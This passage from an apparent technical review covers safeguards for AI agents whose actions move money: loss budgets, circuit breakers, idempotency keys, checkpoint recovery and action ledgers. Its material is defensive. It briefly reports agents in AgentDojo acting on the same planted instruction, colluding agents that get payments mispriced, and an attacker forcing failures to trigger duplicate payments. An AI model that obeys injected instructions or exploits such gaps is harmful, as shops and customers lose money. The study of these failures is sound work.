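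With only the per-agent limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and lost an average of $600,000, or 2.4 times its tolerance. With the irreversibility budget, it stayed within its tolerance in every run, which puts the true failure rate below about 1.3% at 95% confidence. Its average loss was $120,000, or 0.48 times its tolerance. This average follows from the cautious pricing, because a full account has room for 24 orders of $20,000, and each order loses $5,000 on average.

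The gap widened as the number of agents grew. Per-agent limits were enough for ten agents, but the loss reached 9.7 times tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. This is mostly arithmetic, since the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while orders grew in proportion to the number of agents. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept more exposure than that. Still, limits that were safe for ten agents can become unsafe just because the company adds more.

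### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts every agent once the company's observed losses reach a threshold. It is simpler to build because it needs no estimate of future losses. In the simulation, the threshold was the company's loss tolerance. When the breaker registered losses instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times tolerance, and a slightly lower threshold would probably have prevented the excess. When the figures arrived 50 steps late, the loss was 2.2 times tolerance, almost as high as with no breaker. The burst lasted only 50 steps, so most of the orders had gone out by the time the breaker tripped. Real losses on supplier orders may take weeks to appear.

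In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, argue more generally that detection cannot contain an irreversible harm. Their mathematical proof assumes that no review can intercept the action before it takes effect, which makes the conclusion close to true by definition. The proof applies to a breaker that responds to past losses, but not to a budget that can block an order in advance.

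Breakers are more useful when harm is still growing and a halt would stop it. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggests studying market-wide breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A purchasing company could keep a breaker as a second defence against losses larger than its budget allowed for.

### What the budget costs

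The budget let through every routine order before the alert, but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Many of the refused orders may have been good purchases, and the study doesn't estimate what the company lost by missing them. The account also stayed full after the burst, so the software refused routine orders until the budget renewed, possibly including orders from agents that had ignored the alert.

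A larger budget lets more of the burst through but weakens the protection. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler doubled the budget to $500,000, the company exceeded its tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Giving each workflow its own account worked better. When one faulty workflow used up the shared budget, another could complete only 48% of its orders. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised that to 89%.

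People can also approve orders beyond the budget. With up to 50 such approvals in each budget period, 93% of the orders after the burst went through, but this added $75,000 in exposure. The study records this amount separately from overspending because somebody approved it, though the company can still lose the money.

Some agents keep proposing actions after a refusal. Chen gave three models access to a real database under the same controls and found that they differed in how many more actions they proposed after the software refused one. The controls prevented losses with all three models when the budget was low. But an agent that keeps proposing actions can take up a lot of a reviewer's time if each refusal goes to a person.

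### When the prices are wrong

The budget's perfect record depended on charging the correct amounts. The simulation drew losses from a known distribution, so the software could charge exactly the 95th percentile. A real company would have to estimate that figure, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested what happens when the estimate is wrong.

| Pricing | Runs in which the company exceeded its tolerance |
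|---|---|
| Correct | 0% |
| Half the correct charge | 32% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% in the burst, with no change in charges | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges corrected after five steps | 39% |
| Colluding agents have final payments priced as refundable | 77% |

Halving the charges has much the same effect as doubling the budget, so the two failure rates, 32% and 33%, are close. The account now has room for 48 orders of $20,000 instead of 24. Those 48 orders together lose $240,000 on average, so a slightly worse result than average takes the loss past $250,000.

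The fall in recovery is harder to guard against. If the price jump is brief, all the goods the agents bought in the rush lose value together, and the company can't resell any of them for much. Each $20,000 order then loses $15,000 on average, but the software still charges $10,400 to the account. If all 24 orders in a full account came from the burst, the company would lose $360,000 while its account appeared to be within budget.

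Correcting the charges during the burst works only if the software reacts almost immediately. A delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the burst, because the agents request about two and a half orders per step during it, enough to fill an empty account in roughly ten steps.

Charging too much is safer than charging too little, and easier to notice. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the value agents requested went through, so the company would soon see that its agents had nearly stopped buying. An account that is charged too little looks normal until the losses occur. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend high charges where the loss is uncertain. They consider the main unsolved problem to be setting charges that account for shared causes.

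### An earlier proposal for military agents

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, had already proposed an irreversibility budget, for military AI agents. Each tool call *a* has a score ι(*a*) between 0, for a fully reversible action such as a database query, and 1, for one such as authorising the release of a weapon. After *t* calls, the agent has used

*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

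When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show the commander its planned calls and their projected scores, so the commander can step in earlier. Agents in a group also share a limit. In Sahoo's illustrative scenario, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0, which add up to 40.0, but their shared budget is 25.0, so they cannot all use their full individual budgets.

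The score accounts for how many people or systems an action affects, but it is capped at 1, so two actions that score 1 count the same even if one does far more damage. Sahoo's agents add up the scores of actions they have already taken, and the proposal has no step that reserves budget beforehand. Several drones acting at once could therefore exceed the shared limit before any of them paused.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler object that simply adding scores suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large group reacting to the same event. But their own software also adds up its charges, which is why it failed in 59% of runs when recovery fell for all orders at once. Sahoo's proposal has no experimental results to compare, and Sahoo acknowledges that its measures still need calibration.

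Sahoo relies on a person at every pause, which is practical if pauses are rare. Breeden doubts that people can stay involved in every agent action in finance. A budget reduces the number of decisions because people see only the requests that exceed it. In the purchasing case, though, an alert would produce about a hundred such requests in a short time, and a hurried reviewer might well approve them all for the same reason the agents made them.

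### Do agents really act alike?

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for shared behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. About 22% of the tool calls had an outside effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. In 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three attempts each, the choice of outside action depended much more on the task than on the individual agent. This is weak evidence for the purchasing case because every attempt at a task started from the same customer request.

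The AgentDojo runs are a closer match because the agents were working on different tasks when they encountered the same planted instruction. The study covered 35 such instructions, with at least 20 runs each. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest figure was 48%. The benchmarks recorded actions, not losses, so they support the idea of a shared trigger but don't show how much money one could cost.

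Using models from several companies may not make agents more independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. What was left was more alike among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is thin because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models, most of them small.

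Their formula shows why adding agents doesn't average out shared behaviour. If σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so going from eight agents to fifty would lower the variance only from about 0.011 to 0.010.

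Acting alike can help when the agents are right. In a simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every model read the same false commentary, which put the true value 25–30% lower than shown, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

Identical agents can also disagree. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund that might collapse if too many others withdrew. When the fund's prospects were middling, copies of the same language model with the same instructions made different choices because they expected different things of the others. When the prospects were clearly good, none of them withdrew. Simpler AI investors that learn by trial and error all withdrew, even from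 a sound fund. Language-model agents seem most likely to act together when the facts clearly favor one choice, as when a price alert makes buying now look sensible.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used a simulation to test ways to keep AI investment advisers from all selling at once. Spreading clients across more model providers made almost no difference to the worst market-wide sell-offs. Three measures combined reduced those sell-offs by 63%: giving the agents different thresholds for selling, spreading their trades over several days, and limiting their share of trading. Kohli attributes the problem more to automatic rules that react to the same market movements than to shared opinions.

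A company could likewise give its purchasing agents different price thresholds and random delays. Slower selling helps in Kohli's market because buyers have time to return, but fifty purchase orders commit the same money whether they go out in a minute or over a day. A delay benefits the company by giving someone time to notice the rush and stop the remaining orders.

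## Why do agents apply one action twice, and how do idempotency keys prevent it?

Caps and budgets do not stop an accidental second refund. For that, something has to recognise that two requests stand for one refund.

### Four ways to repeat a refund

The most familiar cause is a lost reply. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payment company Stripe, lists three points at which a request can fail. The connection may fail before the request arrives, in which case resending it is safe. It may also break while the server is doing the work, or after the server finishes but before it can reply. A refund agent often can't tell which of these happened, so it risks a double refund if it resends the request and no refund if it doesn't. According to *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, it is fairly simple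 to perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until an answer arrives, but harder to perform it exactly once.

The instruction to act can also arrive twice. Many systems announce events through webhooks, automatic messages that the sender may repeat until the recipient confirms them. If the warehouse's "return received" message reaches the shop twice, it may start two agents that each pay the refund. Panke (2026) notes in *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* that systems vary widely in how they retry such messages and identify repeats.

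Restarting from a checkpoint is a third cause, because it restores the agent's earlier state without undoing what the agent has done since. If the agent saved its state at 10:00, paid a refund at 10:01 and crashed at 10:02, it resumes from the 10:00 state, in which the refund is still unpaid, and may pay it again.

A language model may also repeat a call when nothing has failed. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), which presents a design for business software that agents operate, notes that a model may retry after an ambiguous reply or because the earlier call has dropped out of its context window, the limited text it can process at once. A reply such as "refund accepted for processing" could be ambiguous enough to cause a retry.

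### How the key works, step by step

In the pseudocode below, ordinary software around the agent creates the idempotency key and attaches it to every attempt at the same refund. The shop has already recorded a claim for each broken item, and the model only requests a refund for a particular claim.

```
refund(claim):
    request = storage.get_or_create(claim.id,
                {key: new_random_id(),
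                 order: claim.order,
                 amount: claim.amount})
    for attempt in 1..5:
        reply = provider.send(request)
        if reply is final:
            storage.save_reply(claim.id, reply)
            return reply
        wait 2^attempt seconds, plus a random amount
    return "outcome unknown"
```

The software saves the key before sending the request, because if it crashed after sending but before saving, it would have no key to reuse. Looking up the claim and creating the key must be a single step, or two copies of the agent could create two keys for the same claim. The software also saves the rest of the request so that every retry has the same contents. Leach recommends the growing, partly random waits because many clients retrying at the same moment can overload a recovering server.

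The provider runs this code when a request arrives:

```
handle(account, key, contents):
    begin transaction
        if insert_if_absent(account, key, contents):
            result = pay(contents)
            save_result(account, key, result)
        else:
            saved = read(account, key)
            if saved.contents != contents:
                result = "error: key used for another request"
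            else:
                result = saved.result
    commit
    return result
```

The transaction makes the key, the payment and the result take effect together or not at all. Without it, a crash could leave a key with no payment, so the customer never gets the money, or a payment with no key, so a retry pays again.

Suppose the provider pays the $40, saves the result "refund 981 succeeded", and loses the connection before replying. The shop's software sends the same request again. The provider finds the key, confirms that the contents match, and returns "refund 981 succeeded" without paying again. If the first request had never arrived, the provider would find no key on the second attempt and would pay. If the provider had crashed halfway, the database would have undone the partial work, and the retry would start from the beginning.

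Comparing the contents of requests that share a key catches mistakes by the caller. If a key first used to send $40 arrives again with $400, returning an error is safer than returning the old result, which would lead the caller to believe that $400 had gone out.

A request's contents alone can't show whether it is a repeat. A customer may have bought two pairs of $40 headphones in one order and found both broken. The two refunds have the same customer, order and amount, but the shop owes both, so each needs its own key. Likewise, in a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, Amazon explains that a customer may want two identical rented servers, so it prefers customers to supply an identifier that makes their intention clear. The identifier also appears in the logs, where an auditor can check it.

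### Simultaneous requests and outside systems

Two copies of a request may reach the provider within milliseconds of each other. If the provider looked up the key for both before saving it for either, it would find nothing each time and pay twice. The insertion step in the pseudocode prevents this, as long as the database allows only one record for each account and key. The second request then either waits for the first to finish or fails.

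Waiting works when the payment is a quick change in the provider's own database. It is less practical when the provider has to call another company, and a single database transaction can't cover both companies anyway. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, a tutorial that uses the database Postgres, deals with this problem in a demonstration app for booking rides. The app charges customers through Stripe, and it splits each booking into four phases:

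1. It saves the key and locks it, to show that a request is in progress.
2. It creates a record of the ride and an entry in the audit log.
3. It asks Stripe to charge the card, and saves the identifier of the charge.
4. It queues the emailed receipt, saves the final response and marks the request as finished.

After each phase the app saves a "recovery point" under the key, and a retry continues from the latest one. A second request that arrives while the key is locked gets an error. The lock expires after a set time, so a crash doesn't block the key permanently.

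The app could still crash in phase 3, after Stripe has charged the card but before the app has saved the charge. The retry would then ask Stripe to charge the card again, so that request needs an idempotency key too. The same applies to every system down the line, and the protection ends at the first one that doesn't accept keys. From that point, the caller has to check with the outside system to find out what happened, which is called reconciliation.

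### Stripe's rules

Both versions of Stripe's API support idempotency keys, but they behave differently when a request fails. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and *API v2 overview* describe the rules.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a success | Returns the saved response | Makes no new change and returns an updated response |
| Repeat after a failure | Returns the saved error | Runs the failed work again and returns the new response |
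| How long a key lasts | At least 24 hours | 30 days |
| Requests that accept keys | Those that create or update something | Those and deletions |

Version 1 saves even a "500" error (an internal server fault) and returns it on every retry. This is safe, but the customer still has no refund. The shop could try again with a new key, but that would allow a second payment if the failed attempt did move money. Version 2 avoids this by repeating the failed work under the old key.

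Version 1 saves nothing if it rejects a request before starting work on it, for example because the amount is missing or another request is using the same key. The shop can then correct the request or wait, and send it again. If the shop reuses a key with different parameters, Stripe returns an "idempotency error".

*Idempotency*, a post on the same website as the Postgres tutorial, separates errors that would recur on every retry, such as an invalid name, from errors caused by temporary system conditions. A server can safely save the recurring errors, but if it saves a temporary one, retries with the same key will keep returning that error until the key expires, even after the system has recovered.

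### A standard still in draft

Other payment companies have their own rules, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is trying to agree on common ones. Its working group released a first draft in July 2021 (Jena and Dalal, 2021). The current version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), is still a working-group draft, dated 22 October 2026 and due to expire on 25 April 2027.

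The draft defines a request header, a labelled line sent along with the request, to carry the key. It also assigns an error code to each kind of misuse:

- 400 if the server requires a key and the request has none.
- 422 if the caller reuses a key with different contents.
- 409 if the server is still working on the original request.

The server may compare the contents of requests by computing a fingerprint of the whole request or only of certain fields. The draft recommends random keys because an attacker who guesses a key might retrieve another customer's saved result.

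The working group has not decided what a server should return once the original request has finished. In the previous version, Jena and Dalal (2025) called for the earlier result, whether success or error, as in Stripe's version 1. Under the October 2026 version, the response should be "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", which also allows the approach in Stripe's version 2. Jena and colleagues list this wording as still open for discussion.

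The same error code can mean different things. Primer's *Idempotency Key* says the payment company ignores a repeat of a successful request and returns a 409. Under the IETF draft, a 409 means the original request is still running. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* advises developers to treat a duplicate-request error as a success, because the first attempt has usually worked. That would be right for Primer, but under the draft the original request could still fail. An agent that sees only the code might assume the refund failed and offer the customer store credit as well, so the refund tool should translate the code into "already refunded" or "still in progress".

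The format varies too. PayPal uses a header with a different name, and Square puts the key in the request body. Jena and colleagues caution that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will act on the key. A server that doesn't recognise the header may ignore it and pay twice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, allows a tool to be labelled as idempotent, but the label doesn't change how the server behaves.

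### When a key expires

The payment company Nuvei keeps a key for only fifteen minutes, then treats a request with the same key as new. The Postgres tutorial suggests keeping keys for about 24 hours, because they only need to protect near-term retries.

These periods suit a program that retries within seconds, but agents can stop for much longer. Suppose the reply to a refund request is lost at 17:00 on Friday, the agent stops, and a clerk restarts it at 09:00 on Monday. The agent then retries 64 hours after the original request. Stripe's version 2 would still recognise the key. Nuvei would refund the customer again, and so would Stripe's version 1 if it had already deleted the key.

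Checkpoints can last longer than any of these keys. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, sets no default limit on how long it keeps them. An operator could therefore restore an agent to its state from two months ago, in which every refund issued since then is still pending. The shop's software should save the time of the first attempt with the key and stop automatic retries before the provider's window closes. The shop can keep its own record of paid claims for years.

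### Why the model should not write its own key

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if it survives a restart. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The model generates a random identifier for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then crashes while confirming the receipt, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model no longer has the identifier, so it generates a new one. The bank finds no match and pays again, so Bob receives $1,000. In the bank's records, the two payments look like separate, legitimate transfers.

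Ordinary programs can make the same mistake. The AWS documentation warns that when software resumes by replaying its steps, a key generated outside a saved step changes. The remedy is to generate the key in its own step, so that the system saves the key and reads it back on replay. A programmer can set this up once for all payments. Telling a model to reuse its earlier key would not help after a restart, because the restored model has no record of that key. Switching off the deliberate randomness in the model's output does not help either because, as Zheng and colleagues note, small rounding differences in the hardware can still lead to different text.

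A March 2026 experiment tested this failure with Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that used the identifiers to detect duplicate transfers. The agent duplicated the transfer in all ten trials with a restart and in none of the ten without one. That result puts the true rate after a restart above roughly 70% at 95% confidence, for this one model and setup. The outcome was nearly certain in advance, though, because two random identifiers almost never match. The experiment confirms that the restart causes the duplicates, but it didn't test the obvious remedy of storing the identifier outside the agent.

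Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of problems with the outside effects of tool calls, including at least one for every framework. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. In CrewAI, a whole team of agents ran twice and sent emails again. In n8n, retries repeated charges, and in Claude Code a tool ran a second time after the user had approved it. The reports don't show how often duplicates happen, because popular frameworks attract more reports. Some reports concern other faults, such as an undo in the coding tool Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

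### Replaying the old result or starting a new branch

For existing frameworks, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible call with its arguments and result. After a restart, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. The model would ignore details that naturally change between runs, such as identifiers and times, and compare those that reflect the intention, such as the recipient and the amount.

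If the new call matches a logged one, ACRFence would return the logged result without running the call again. If the call differs, for example in its recipient, ACRFence would block it and show the agent the earlier record. The agent could then go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch, which marks the call as a deliberate departure from the original run.

Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a call or be tricked. It would probably struggle most with legitimate repeats. If the user does owe Bob a second $500, the second transfer would look just like the first, and the agent would receive the old result. The log could also lack a result to replay if the whole system crashes after the bank has paid but before the bank's reply reaches the log.

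### What happens when agents resume

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues measured how often restoring a checkpoint causes problems. They ran 347 tasks in each of five frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), or 1,735 runs in all. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure after restoring the checkpoint | Share of runs |
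|---|---|
| Repeating the same steps led to a different result that affected the task | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint lacked internal state that the agent needed | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside had changed that the agent relied on | 11.4% |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent had no record of it | 2.3% |

The last failure leads to duplicate payments. It was rare because most tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had lasting effects on outside services. The figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that pay refunds all day. The most common failure can also cause duplicates. A resumed agent may issue $40 of store credit instead of repeating the refund, and an idempotency key on the refund request would not catch that.

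Wu and colleagues also produced a duplicate payment in LangGraph, using a workflow based on a banking task from AgentDojo. A user approves an invoice, and the next step pays it and fetches the receipt. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after the whole step finishes. The payment went through but the receipt request failed, so the latest checkpoint still showed the invoice as approved and unpaid. When the agent resumed, it paid again under the same approval. An attacker who can cause failures could exploit this gap. A restored agent may also reuse a one-time approval unless the receiving server keeps its own record of used approvals.

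Splitting the payment and the receipt into separate steps would shorten the gap, but the agent could still crash between paying and saving the checkpoint. Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. Recovery failed in 90 cases (93.8%) when the agent acted first, since an agent with no record of its action can repeat it. It failed in 93 cases (96.9%) when the agent recorded the action first, since the agent can then skip an action that never happened. They interrupted every workflow at the worst moment, so the rates don't indicate how often agents fail in normal use.

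An idempotency key avoids the choice because the agent saves only its intention before acting. A record such as "Pay this refund under key 7Q" is correct whether or not the money has gone out, and the agent can send the request again in either case. If the LangGraph workflow had created a key when the user approved the invoice and saved it in that checkpoint, both payment requests would have carried the same key, and the payment service could have ignored the second.

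By default, AWS runs an interrupted step again. For services that don't accept idempotency keys, it has a setting that records a step as started before running it. If the step is interrupted, the software then reports an error instead of running it again. The developer must also turn off automatic retries, because the setting covers only a single attempt. The customer can't receive two refunds but may receive none, so someone has to check whether the refund went through.

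### Computed keys and issued keys

Pan and Hou have the software compute each key from the request. Their system has 85 tools for managing work orders at a chain of shops, and 40 of those tools change something. The developer of each tool lists the input fields that define an action. If a second request has the same values in those fields within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result. AWS offers a similar feature, which computes the key from the whole request or a chosen part of it.

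This design doesn't rely on the model's memory, and the key stays the same after a restart if the fields are unchanged. Whether the key prevents duplicate actions then depends on which fields the developer picks.

The customer with two broken pairs of headphones is owed the same $40 refund twice. If the key comes from the order number and the amount, both refunds get the same key. The tool then returns the first result without issuing the second refund, and the agent tells the customer that both have gone through. Nobody may notice until the customer complains, because the tool reports a success. Including a number for each individual item would give the two refunds different keys.

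A reworded retry causes the opposite problem. If the fields include the reason for the refund, new wording produces a new key, and the customer receives $80. Leaving out the reason prevents this. Pan and Hou's tools also accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" in place of an exact identifier. Different descriptions of the same branch would produce different keys, so the software should first look up the branch's identifier and compute the key from that.

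Alternatively, the software around the agent can issue a random key for each tool call and save it with the request. Two intended refunds then get different keys, so both go through. After a restart, the software can resend the saved request under the same key. It should not attach the old key to a newly worded request, because a provider that compares the contents will reject it. The rejection would prevent a second payment, but the agent might misread the error.

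Generating a key for each call doesn't prevent a duplicate refund if the model loses track of the first one and requests it again. The software treats this as a new call and generates a new key, so the provider pays twice. The key therefore needs to be tied to something the model doesn't create, such as the claim for one broken item in the pseudocode above.

| Source of the key | Two intended $40 refunds | Reworded retry after a restart | Model forgets the refund and asks again |
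|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | Pays both | Pays twice | Pays twice |
| Computed from all fields | Pays only one if the wording is the same | Pays twice | Pays twice if the wording differs |
| Computed from order number and amount | Pays only one | Pays once | Pays once |
| Issued for each tool call | Pays both | Pays once if the software resends the saved request | Pays twice |
| Issued for each claim | Pays both | Pays once | Pays once |

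These outcomes follow from the designs and assume that the keys haven't expired. Pan and Hou tested their tools on 50 tasks. Agents completed 88% of the tasks with these tools and 64% with conventional ones, but Pan and Hou didn't count duplicate actions.

Using one key per claim also requires the shop to create only one claim per returned item. If a duplicated webhook creates two claims for the same item, each gets its own key and the customer receives $80, so the shop should identify claims by the item, not the message. A key sent to the payment provider can't prevent the agent from issuing store credit after a refund, because the credit is in the shop's own database. To prevent that, the refund and store credit tools both have to check and update the same claim before issuing anything.

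## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether an action took effect?

An idempotency key makes a request safe to repeat only if the provider accepts keys and the key has not expired. Suppose the headphone shop's provider ignores keys. The agent requests a $40 refund and has no reply after 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, it may still be in the provider's queue, or the provider may have paid the refund but its reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. Engineers call this an unknown outcome.

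### Three wrong guesses

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) identifies three errors an agent can make at this point. If it retries, the customer may receive $80. If it assumes the refund succeeded and closes the claim, the customer may receive nothing. The agent may also charge the $40 back to the customer's card to return to a known starting point. If the refund never went out, a customer who already paid for broken headphones loses another $40.

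The table shows the net amount the customer receives in each case. The correct amount is $40, or $0 where the agent cancels the refund.

| Agent's response | Request never arrived | Request still in the queue | Refund paid, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Assume success | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Cancel with a $40 charge | −$40 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait, and keep the claim open | $0 | $40 | $40 |
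| Retry with the original key, if the provider recognises it | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Waiting moves the same money as assuming success, but the claim stays open, so the shop can still correct a missing refund.

Trofimov and Novikov count the cancelling charge as an error even if the refund went through, because the agent had no evidence of a refund to cancel. A cancellation command avoids this error if it checks for the refund and acts only when it finds one. Abandoning the refund without cancelling it isn't safe either, because the provider may have paid out money that the shop's books don't show.

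### Why the connection alone cannot settle it

Sending more messages doesn't remove the doubt. The provider's confirmation can get lost, and so can any acknowledgement the shop sends back. Whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. A 1975 proof shows that no exchange over an unreliable channel, however long, can make both sides certain.

The agent could instead ask the provider for a list of recent refunds and resend only if this one is missing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this check can't guarantee exactly one refund from a provider that ignores keys. The proof compares a request that vanished with one that will go through after a long delay. To guarantee the refund when the request has vanished, the agent must resend by some time *T*. Suppose the delay is longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a payment takes to appear on the provider's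 list. Until it resends, the agent sees a timeout and an empty list in both cases, so it resends in both. The delayed request then goes through as well, and the customer receives $80.

The agent can avoid this problem if the provider guarantees to process or drop every request within a maximum time Δ. It waits for Δ plus the lag λ, after which an empty list reliably shows that the request did not take effect. With a ten-minute maximum and a two-minute lag, it would wait twelve minutes. Li notes that few providers publish such a maximum.

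Li also tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way.

When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the success rate to only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When services accepted idempotency keys and software attached them, the success rate under the same varied delays was 94%, with a run time of a minute and a half.

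A lookup that doesn't show pending requests can be worse than none. For actions without idempotency keys, the duplicate rate among the strongest models was about 30% when the agent could look up the action and 13% when it could not. With no way to check, the agents asked a simulated human operator in 87% of cases. That operator always knew whether the action had taken effect, but a real one, such as a shop clerk, might not.

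### What the receiver has to provide

The missing evidence has to come from the receiver. Trofimov and Novikov list three forms it can take:

- **A safe repeat.** An idempotency key provides this.
- **A status query.** The agent asks what happened to a particular request.
- **A durable receipt.** The receiver keeps a lasting acknowledgement that the agent can collect later. A receipt number doesn't help if it gets lost along with the reply.

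Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give an exact rule for when this evidence justifies a retry *a*:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

Here *o* is what the agent has observed, *c* is what the receiver guarantees, and *W* is the set of all situations consistent with both. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∧ means "and". A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the original request has ended without effect in every situation in *W*. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it happens not to duplicate the action. A "not found" response usually doesn't meet the second condition, because the original request may still be pending.

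Having ordinary software apply the rule is safer than leaving it to the model. Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna which key was valid but also showed it an invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but it shows that a misleading label can keep a model from reusing a valid key it already has.

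Even a perfect status query can't always tell an agent the outcome, because the outcome may not be settled yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulated 321 orders in which a customer's payment was still pending and the merchant had to decide whether to ship. One policy, which took no irreversible action until a reliable query returned a final status, made the right decision in 85.4% of runs. Most of its losses came from payments that settled after the shipping deadline, where it lost an average of $245 per order.

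Another policy shipped at the first sign of payment and was right in 65.7% of runs, the second-best score. It scored well because most payments succeed. But Sharma also built pairs of orders that looked identical at the time of the decision, only one of which would be paid. On those pairs, this policy lost more money than any other.

### Keeping an action ledger

An action ledger is a lasting record of what an agent intends to do and how far it has got. For the refund it works as follows:

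1. The software checks that the agent may pay the refund. It then saves an entry with the claim, the amount and the key, and marks it "reserved".
2. It changes the entry to "in progress" and saves that change.
3. It sends the request to the provider.
4. When a final reply arrives, it saves the reply and marks the entry "complete".
5. After a timeout or a restart, it looks for a saved reply. If it finds none, it asks the provider about the request.
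6. If the provider confirms the payment, the software marks the entry "complete". If the provider confirms that the request ended without paying, the software sends it again. If the provider can't say, the software repeats the request under the same key while the key is valid, and otherwise marks the entry "unresolved".

The second step has to come before the third, so that an entry still marked "reserved" after a crash means no request went out and the agent can send one. An entry marked "in progress" means only that a request may have gone out. If the software sent the request first and changed the entry afterwards, a crash in between would leave a paid refund marked "reserved", and the agent would pay it again.

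The status check needs three possible answers, which Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) label true, false and unknown in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Their software resends the action only after "false" and checks again after "unknown". The check also has to compare details such as the amount, because a $4 refund on the right order doesn't settle a $40 claim. The three researchers acknowledge that duplicates can still occur without idempotency keys, which is the case Li's proof covers.

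An unresolved refund still counts toward any velocity cap or budget. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control layer for company agents, never automatically returns the allowance that an unresolved action used, and it marks an unknown outcome as completed only when the outside system provides matching evidence.

A ledger cannot replace evidence from the service that receives the action. In a test of *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on several kinds of machine, the researchers stopped an agent just after an outside service had saved its action and before the agent could record it. In one version, the agent correctly paused because its journal showed an unknown result, but the caller then chose to retry, which duplicated the action in all six runs. Another version had a setting that marked reconciliation as available, although the service ignored idempotency keys, and it also duplicated the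 action in all six runs.

### Xu's test of duplicates and recovery

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what each part of this arrangement does. The experiment used a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, and a separate target system that recorded every change it made. The agent could add an alert, create or update a support ticket, or move a case from one state to another. Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each platform, 4,000 trials had no fault.

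The other trials used ten types of fault. The runtime could crash after reserving an action, before the target acted, or after the target acted but before the ledger recorded it. The reply could get lost or arrive late. Saving the evidence of an action or marking the action complete could fail. The remaining faults were a pause or forced stop, a repeated request, an invalid permission, and tampering with saved evidence.

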